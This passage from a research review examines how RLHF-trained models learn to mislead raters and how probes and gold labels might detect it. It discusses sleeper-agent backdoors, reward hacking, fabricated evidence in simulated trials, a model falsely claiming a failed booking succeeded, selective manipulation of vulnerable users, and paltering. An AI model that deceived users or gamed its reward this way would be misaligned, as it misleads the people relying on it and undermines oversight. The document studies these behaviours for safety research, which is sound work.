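As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on ground truth and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. On the reading questions, the arguments for wrong answers were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. These results suggest that the models learned to mislead because of flaws in the proxies rather than reinforcement learning itself.

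### A probe that caught a planted backdoor

The researchers then tested whether a probe could detect the misleading outputs. They started with a method that had worked on "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The method compares a model's activations on two short texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the activations gives a direction, and the probe scores each program by how far the model's activations on it lie along that direction.

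Wen and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the single direction, varied the layer and other settings, and reported the best result. The AUROC was 0.993 on the sleeper agent but close to 0.5 on their own RLHF-trained model. Reporting the best result favours the probe, so an unlucky setting alone does not explain the failure.

Wen and colleagues concluded that a method that works on deliberately created deception may not work on deception that arises by accident. They call misleading behaviour intended if researchers steer the model towards it through its reward, training data or prompt. The sleeper agents count as intended because of their training data and trigger. Models instructed to deceive people also count, as do models trained on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues classed their own result as unintended because they had used ordinary data, ordinary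 prompts and a common kind of reward.

The two models also differ in that only the sleeper agent has a trigger. Its flawed programs appear when the trigger does, so a probe can separate them from its good programs by detecting the trigger, or the model's response to it, without detecting any bug. To find the RLHF-trained model's faulty programs, a probe would need some internal trace of whether the program worked, and a question about being a helpful AI may have little to do with that.

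### What the model could see

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to extend the study to AI feedback. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and again saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly during training. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published pre-RLHF model already chose B for 88.5% of questions, which the original researchers hadn't known.

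A model that always answers B chooses its answer by position, regardless of what happened in the story. It resembles a consultant whose side depends on the order of the options.

The likely cause was the cut to 482 tokens described earlier. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each shortened story with the original, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. A model that answered the remaining 12% or so correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 56%. The original model scored about 52% before RLHF and 50% afterwards, so it had little room to improve by reading. It could have done somewhat better by using clues in the wording of the options, which may explain how training on the truth raised accuracy in the control.

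The reward models had no access to the story. The judges in the debate experiments didn't either, but they had verified quotes and, in some conditions, an opposing argument or a chance to ask questions. A reward model given only the question, the options and one argument can't check a quote, so it can reward little except how convincing the argument sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required a newer version of Llama, because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average story contains. They also had the model reason before answering, and revised the reward model's prompt to include checks on quotes. A third run kept the new model and reasoning but cut the story as before.

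| Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Original | About 50% | Yes |
| Cut | New | Close to chance | No |
| Full | New | 72%, up from 49% | No |

The full story clearly made a large difference to accuracy, but it is less clear what stopped the reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). Chandna and colleagues' third run had the same cuts and showed no reward hacking by their measure, so either the new model or the new prompts must have contributed. That run doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking.

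Their measure also requires accuracy to fall, so a model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more persuasive would pass, even though it would mislead people in the way Wen and colleagues describe. Nobody asked people how convincing the model with 72% accuracy was on the 28% of questions it got wrong. The re-examination has no new human ratings and covers only one of the three settings. In programming, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

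The original researchers replied that they had deliberately designed flawed reward models to study the effects of flawed supervision, but had never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They said that withholding the story imitated hurried raters, that the cuts were common practice, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They accepted that there is no sharp line between intended and unintended behaviour.

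Their defence of the reward model is partly reasonable, because some raters do judge an answer without reading the source, although the raters in this study had the story in front of them. The defence doesn't extend to the model being trained. If that model also lacks the evidence, it has to guess, and a developer would want to fix that first. The reply is also in tension with the original paper's claim to study behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more generally that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before they can guide critical safety decisions.

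The criticism does not apply to the human judgments. Whatever taught the model to argue that way, people with the full story and three minutes accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers after training. Researchers could still use the answers, verdicts and gold labels to compare raters with another source of judgment, such as a probe on a stronger model that has read the whole story.

### Did the model know it was wrong?

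On most of the reading questions, the model had no hidden knowledge for a probe to find because of the cuts. The programming model had usually seen the whole problem, but it may not have known whether its program worked. Wen and colleagues don't describe any check of what the models knew.

Such a check would be fairly easy to run, because the full tests can label as many of the model's programs as a researcher needs. Repeating it on the model from before RLHF would show whether training had removed the information or only changed how the model used it.

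Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that the answer can change during training. They used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. They trained a small language model to act as prosecutor, rewarding it for making a larger model, acting as juror, more confident that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any claim the list didn't support counted as a fabrication.

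A more sceptical rater led to more fabrication. When the juror started out doubtful, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Nearly every trial then contained at least one, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral.

The researchers tested whether the prosecutor recognised its own fabrications by showing it the case and asking whether a given claim was true. In one case, about a man killed during a ghost scare in 1804, the claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. They asked about such claims both on their own and in the middle of the trial, with an instruction to answer truthfully.

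Any given version of the model found fabrications from later in training easier to recognise, but later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications. Every version was worse at recognising them in the middle of a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination, where the model fails to notice that the claim is unsupported.

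A knowledge check done before training may therefore not hold for the trained model, and a check done outside the conversation may overestimate what the model recognises within it. But these results cover only the model's stated answers. Its activations may still have distinguished supported claims from fabricated ones after its answers stopped doing so, which would be a good test for a probe. The same AI model played the juror and decided which claims were fabrications, so people should check a sample of those labels.

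### Approval from simulated users

Some tasks make it easy to confirm that the model had the relevant information. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one task, a user asks for a restaurant booking, and the booking system returns an error that only the model sees. After training, the model told users that it had booked the table.

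This setup comes close to what a testbed for internal signals needs. The user's mistake is predictable, because nobody can see a failed booking that the model hides. The gold label comes from the booking system, and the evidence is in the model's input. A researcher would still need to confirm that the activations distinguish failed bookings from successful ones. The testbed would also need to include successful bookings, since a probe could otherwise score perfectly by labeling every confirmation false.

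Williams and colleagues also found that models can learn to mislead selectively. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved well with the rest. We would expect only about five such users in a random sample of 250 conversations, so the model's average behaviour could look harmless. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity also often missed the problem.

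The researchers compare this behaviour to a backdoor that nobody planted. A probe could separate harmful answers from good ones by recognising vulnerable users, just as a probe on a sleeper agent could detect its trigger. Intent is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a probe can detect the behaviour. To rule out this shortcut, a testbed should include both true and false answers to vulnerable users, and both to other users.

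In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models increasingly contradicted product descriptions and invented details, such as a higher death toll than the one in a news article. The source documents could supply the gold labels, and the model doesn't have to guess the facts because the description or article is in its input.

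Mathematics provides a stricter ground truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model solved competition-style problems and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. The judge's verdicts alone determined the reward, and the researchers used the known answers only for evaluation. As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

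Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

Unlike the reading model, this model was given the whole problem, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. A researcher could select problems that the model solved reliably at its peak but later got wrong, then test whether a probe on the later version could still identify the right answers. That would show whether the model had kept some of the ability that no longer appeared in its answers. Kenton and colleagues didn't test probes, and their misled rater was an AI, so a researcher would also need to compare its mistakes with people's.

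### Approval from real users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators, who usually follow instructions, from ordinary users, whose reactions have already caused problems in products.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts could also lead the model to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

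Users often send a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a heart on a false message doesn't always mean the user believed it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related problem with thumbs-up ratings in a production system. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common, and often didn't give them to useful clarifying questions. The team used predictions of these ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, and did not train on them directly. To turn such data into a testbed, researchers would have to select messages that make factual claims and check those claims independently.

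Misleading answers can be hard to label, even when they increase along with ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, while unverified claims and paltering became more common on a test involving marketing. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, so a probe that checks each statement separately would miss it.

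Approval training may also be blamed for habits the model already had. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models and found that most of it was present before the stage that uses preferences between answers. That stage raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The finding doesn't contradict the human study by Wen and colleagues, because these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and agreeing with a user's politics is different from defending a false answer. But it does mean that a testbed should measure the model before and after approval training.

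One test that Yang and colleagues used could also help evaluate probes. The model first answers a mathematical or medical question, and a simulated user then argues increasingly forcefully for a different answer. The test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The model's initial correct answer is reasonable but imperfect evidence that it knew the truth, since it may have guessed. A researcher could apply a probe before and after the model gives in, and see whether the score follows the correct answer or the user's.

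## Gold labels that share the raters' mistakes

How much harm wrong gold labels do depends mainly on which items they fall on.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the signal is right on 870 and the raters on 800. They disagree on 230, where the signal is right 150 times and the raters 80 times. Suppose 40 of the gold labels are wrong, so that right answers to those items count as mistakes and mistakes count as right answers. If the signal and the raters agree on a mislabeled item, their scores change by the same amount and the signal's lead stays the same. If they disagree, one loses an item and the other gains it, so the lead changes by two.

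| Where the 40 wrong gold labels fall | Signal's score | Raters' score | Signal's lead | Signal's share of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 87% | 80% | 7 points | 65% |
| On the raters' mistakes | 85% | 84% | 1 point | 52% |
| At random | 84.0% | 77.6% | 6.4 points | 64% |
| On the signal's mistakes, where the raters were right | 91% | 76% | 15 points | 83% |

If all 40 labels repeat the raters' mistakes, we would expect the signal to be right on 30 of those items, because it is right on 75% of the items the raters get wrong. Those 30 items are now scored as correct for the raters and wrong for the signal. Of the disagreements, the signal is scored correct on 150 − 30 = 120 and the raters on 80 + 30 = 110, so the signal leads by 10 items in 1,000. McNemar's statistic falls from 21.3 to 0.4, and a researcher would conclude that the signal is no better than the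 raters.

If the 40 errors fall at random, they affect 4% of every group on average. The signal loses 6 of the 150 disagreements it had won and gains 3.2 of the 80 the raters had won. The split becomes 147.2 to 82.8, a lead of 64.4 items. In general, random errors at a rate *e* multiply the lead by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.92 here. Random errors would have to affect about 43% of the labels to shrink the lead to one percentage point (10 items), as the 40 shared errors do.

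If all 40 labels repeat the signal's own mistakes on items the raters got right, the split becomes 190 to 40 and the lead more than doubles. This could happen if a model similar to the one being probed supplied the answer key.

Only 35 wrong labels would erase the lead if they all fell on items where the signal was right and the raters were wrong. That is 3.5% of the labels, and ordinary benchmarks often have a higher error rate.

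### How many gold labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. For each dataset, they had a model predict labels for items it had not been trained on, and flagged the labels that conflicted with its most confident predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and on average 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a majority of workers agreed with the model's alternative for only 1,428 of the 2,916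 errors, so some of the items counted as errors may have no clear answer.

Language benchmarks have similar problems. Gema, Leang and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the source of Bowman and colleagues' exam questions. Fourteen experts reviewed them, tracing questions to their original sources where they could. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain one. If Bowman and colleagues' questions were typical, six or seven of the 100 that people answered with the assistant were faulty, so some of the group's 22 apparent mistakes may have been errors in the answer key.

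Many of MMLU's errors were copying mistakes. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the original option D disappeared. These mistakes have little to do with what people believe, so they probably act like random errors. A wrong answer that the question's writer believed is more likely to match what raters believe.

Harder benchmarks tend to have more errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 specialist questions. The organisers discarded any exact-answer question that a model got right. A question with a wrong answer key usually survives such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers also did not have to solve questions that would take more than five minutes.

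The same thing happens when a testbed keeps only the questions that people get wrong. In the 1,000-item example with 40 random errors in the key, the raters contradict the key on 224 items. On 32 of these, the raters are right and the key is wrong, so keeping only the raters' apparent mistakes raises the share of faulty labels from 4% to 14%. This is another reason for caution with the hard subset of QuALITY and with GPQA Diamond.

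Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam depend on what counts as an error. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. The audit found published evidence that directly contradicted 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers. The exam's organisers then did their own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to reject an answer.

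Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so these counts do not give the number of wrong answers. When they rescored models on items whose question or answer had changed, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14% to 52%.

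Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty questions had hidden the models' ability. That is probably true of many questions, but models also helped with the audit by attempting each question eight times and suggesting repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but some of the increase may still have come from bringing the answer key closer to the models' answers.

One revised question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how much of the text the target would accept if the same model were used for both. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because graphics chips can round the two calculations differently. The reviewers changed the answer to all of it, which is true of the algorithm in theory. Both answers are defensible unless the question specifies theory or real hardware.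 A textbook, or a model trained on textbooks, would give the revised answer.

Having experts write the problems does not prevent these errors either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a review of its mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted, led to corrections in 135 and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the collection. A month earlier, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

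LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid, which would be 16 of the 198. Yet the best model in the previous comparison missed only nine. If the estimate is right, that model matched the key on at least seven invalid questions. It may have memorised the key or made the same mistakes as the writers, or the questions may have been flawed in ways that still left the intended answer clear. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation in MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, where models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones.

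### What an audit leaves unchecked

Checking every label takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the ones that models dispute. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks this way in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On 1,140 questions, most of their models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these, found that the key was wrong on 238 (23.8%) and right on 653, and left the rest unresolved. The researchers stress that 23.8% is the share of disputed labels that were wrong, not the error rate of the benchmarks. The audit did not estimate how many of the labels that the models accepted were wrong.

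Those unexamined errors can inflate the signal's measured lead. Suppose an auditor checks every item where the signal disagrees with the key and always finds the right answer. With 40 random errors, the auditor corrects about 35 and misses about 5, on which the signal and the key are both wrong. The signal's measured lead rises from 6.4 points to 7.6, above the true value of 7. If all 40 errors repeat the signal's mistakes, the signal never disagrees with the key on those items, so the auditor corrects none of them and the false lead of 15 points remains.

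Medical researchers have made the same mistake when evaluating diagnostic tests. They compared a new test with an established one and retested only the patients on whom the two disagreed. Statisticians criticised this practice, known as discrepant analysis, because it can correct errors that count against the new test while leaving those that favour it.

More capable models may not solve the problem, because they may learn a dataset's systematic mistakes and then fail to flag them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image-recognition models reproduced such errors more often than smaller ones did. On images whose labels the workers had corrected, the larger models matched the original labels more often than the smaller ones but matched the corrected labels less often.

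Auditors can also look for unusual statistical patterns in many models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used this approach on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged for experts were faulty. But that figure does not show how many faulty questions it missed. Stanford AI Lab's post about the work reports that individual methods found many faults early and then levelled off, and that different methods found different faults. Combining methods should therefore help, although they all depend on how models answer.

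People who check the flagged items have misconceptions of their own. If 60% of the public believes that New York City is the capital of New York State, a majority of five randomly chosen checkers would confirm the error 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 would do so 85% of the time. Adding checkers therefore makes the wrong answer look more certain. The workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study were mostly judging things they could see or read for themselves, where shared misconceptions are probably less common, but some corrections that all five workers supported were still wrong.

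An audit may also leave the answer key unchecked. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests models with misleading passages. Six annotators audited a sample of its items, checking whether the passages supported the intended answers but assuming that the underlying facts were correct.

For a testbed, a better plan is to check every item on which the signal and the raters disagree, whether the gold label matches the signal or the raters. In the example, these 230 items include every gold label that could affect the lead. The checkers should not see the key, the raters' verdicts or the signal. To estimate the accuracy of the signal and the raters separately, the researcher also needs to check a random sample of the other 770 items. If a sample of 100 has no wrong labels, the error rate among the 770 could still be about 3%, or 23 wrong labels.

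### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Without a trusted key, a researcher might try to work out the truth from how the raters agree and disagree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the standard method in 1979. In the yes-or-no version, each item is true with probability *π*, and each rater has one chance of saying yes to a true item and another of saying yes to a false one. The probability of a set of verdicts *v*₁ to *vₘ* is

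P(*v*₁, …, *vₘ*) = *π* × P(*v*₁ | true) × … × P(*vₘ* | true) + (1 − *π*) × P(*v*₁ | false) × … × P(*vₘ* | false)

A program usually starts with the majority verdict on each item and uses it to estimate every rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well when some raters are careless and others are careful. But the program multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true answer is known.

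Suppose five raters judge 1,000 items, and each departs from their common opinion at random 5% of the time. If the common opinion is always right, every rater is 95% accurate. If it is wrong on 200 items, every rater's accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The same verdicts fit both cases, so the method estimates each rater's accuracy at 95% in both. In the earlier notation for the vault problem, it recovers *h*, what the raters would say, instead of *y*, the truth. Adding raters who share the common opinion makes the estimate of *h* more precise.

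Assuming that raters' errors are independent can make the raters look much more accurate than they are. Among the programming raters studied by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the correlation between raters' verdicts was 0.63. If their errors had been independent, their verdicts would have had a correlation of √0.63, or about 0.79, with the truth, but the actual correlation was 0.49.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when the test they use as a reference is imperfect. Let *a* be the true accuracy of a new test and *e* the error rate of the reference. Let *c* be the share of cases on which both are wrong, minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent. For yes-or-no results, the new test's measured accuracy is

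*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* + 2*c*

If the errors are independent, *c* is zero and a reasonably good test looks worse than it is. If the tests tend to fail on the same patients, *c* is positive and the new test can look better than it is. When the key repeats 40 of the raters' mistakes, *a* is 0.80 and *e* is 0.04. The raters and the key are both wrong on 40 items, instead of the 8 expected if their errors were independent, so *c* is 0.032 and the measured accuracy is 0.768 + 0.008 + 0.064 = 0.84, as in the table.

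Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible patterns of results, and the proportions of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test. Estimating them leaves no information to check whether the errors are independent. More tests allow some checks, but not for a mistake that all the tests share.

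A formula that corrects for a judge's errors has the same weakness. Choi and colleagues treat an AI judge as an imperfect medical test and estimate the share of outputs that are correct as

(acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. Suppose 150 of 250 outputs are correct. The judge accepts 135 of those and 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is 74%. With the true rates, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is correct. But if the gold labels mark 20 of the wrongly accepted outputs as correct, the false positive rate appears to be 30/80 and the sensitivity 155/170. The formula then gives 0.68, which exactly reproduces the error in the gold labels.

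### When a model supplies the gold labels

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to make fewer false claims, using its own internal features as the reward. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as history and law. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly five million claims and searched the web to decide whether each was supported. It judged every claim twice, and a claim counted as undecided if the two verdicts differed.

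The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations to imitate these labels. When the probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, correct or withdraw it. Gemini graded hundreds of thousands of these corrections and withdrawals, and the researchers trained two more probes to imitate the grades. Those two probes provided the main reward for reinforcement learning. The final system generated 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. It reduced false claims by 58%, and most of the reduction came from leaving the corrections in the answer while Gemma wrote the rest.

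Gemini 2.5 Pro also measured the 58%, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the training labels. The researchers acknowledge that this makes most of the labels "internally consistent by construction". They checked more than 500 random examples by hand with their own web searches, but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini.

If Gemma repeated a popular error that Gemini also makes, Gemini would label the claim as supported, the probe would be trained not to flag it, and the final evaluation would miss it. Gemma's original answers contained about 17.5 false claims each by Gemini's count. If Gemini had missed another five per answer and training had left those unchanged, the system would have removed about 10 of 22.5 false claims, a reduction of 45% instead of 58%. That would still be a large improvement, but nobody knows how many false claims Gemini missed.

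The shared grader creates a bigger problem for the comparison between the probes and Gemma's own judgment. When the researchers generated 256 responses to each detected error and used the probes to choose one, the chosen response properly corrected or withdrew the claim about 34% of the time, compared with about 22% when Gemma rated the responses itself. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain information that it cannot express when asked. But the probes had learned from Gemini's grades, Gemma had not, and Gemini also graded the chosen responses. Some of the difference may therefore come from the probes learning Gemini's standards.

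The researchers' method for scoring the probe's detections also resembles discrepant analysis. If the probe flagged a claim that matched nothing on Gemini's list of errors, Gemini checked it directly, and the detection counted as correct if Gemini found the claim unsupported. This is reasonable, because Gemini may have left the claim off its list. But listed errors that the probe missed got no equivalent second check, so the procedure could only raise the probe's apparent precision.

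None of this undermines the study's claim about cost. The researchers estimated that using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with at least $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The grader is the right standard for testing whether a probe can cheaply imitate it, but testing whether a probe can correct a misled grader requires labels from another source.

A model from another company would help, but probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because capable models tend to make the same mistakes (Goel et al., 2025). At the rates Gorbett and colleagues measured, a researcher who used one model to check another and assumed their errors were independent would underestimate by almost a third the number of false claims that both models accepted.

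Gold labels from mixed sources can hide the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a test of code quality in which senior engineers scored 15 directories and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this is an example of the problem the paper is about. In a separate test on legal compliance, faulty software had reversed some of the human reviewers' labels. An AI system rewriting a prompt to match the labels deleted correct rules because they conflicted with a wrong label.

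### Choosing a more independent source

The table ranks sources of gold labels roughly by how independent they are of the raters, starting with the most independent.

| Source of gold labels | Example | How the raters' mistakes can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A program generates a sum and its answer, or someone plants a bug | The builder may share the raters' misunderstanding of the task |
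| Execution or proof checking | Software runs a program or checks each step of a proof | People may test only the obvious cases, or state the theorem wrongly |
| Recorded facts | A booking system logs a failed reservation | The person who made the record may have held the same false belief |
| Later outcomes | A tumour appears after a doctor called a scan clear | The same doctors may decide who gets a follow-up test |
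| Experts using another method | A specialist measures something that the raters estimated | Experts and raters may have learned from the same sources |
| More raters of the same kind | Other readers answer without a time limit | They may share any mistake that extra time does not fix |

The order can change with the details. A machine's record is usually more independent than one based on someone's opinion, and an expert who repeats the raters' method belongs near the bottom. When the gold label is a later outcome, the model may have lacked the information to predict it. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't show hidden knowledge, and the researcher still needs a knowledge check.

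Gold labels can also be wrong even when they are independent of the raters. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, even though software runs the tests. Proof checking is stricter, but a valid proof will pass even if someone stated the problem incorrectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 open problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Fifty of the statements came from an existing collection, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Epoch AI warns that some of them may contain errors.

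When accuracy and independence conflict, a somewhat less accurate but independent key is often the better choice. In the 1,000-item example, random errors in the key on 10% of items would reduce the signal's lead from 7 points to 5.6, while errors on only 4% would reduce it to 1 point if they all repeated the raters' mistakes. The noisier key would require more items for the same statistical confidence, but it would not systematically favour the raters.

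Builders can sometimes redesign a task to get a more independent answer key. QuALITY uses existing stories, so its gold labels have to come from people reading them. A builder could instead commission new stories and have each writer record the important facts, such as whether the rulers of Earth are robots or aliens, before starting. Readers would then only need to check that the finished story was consistent with those facts.
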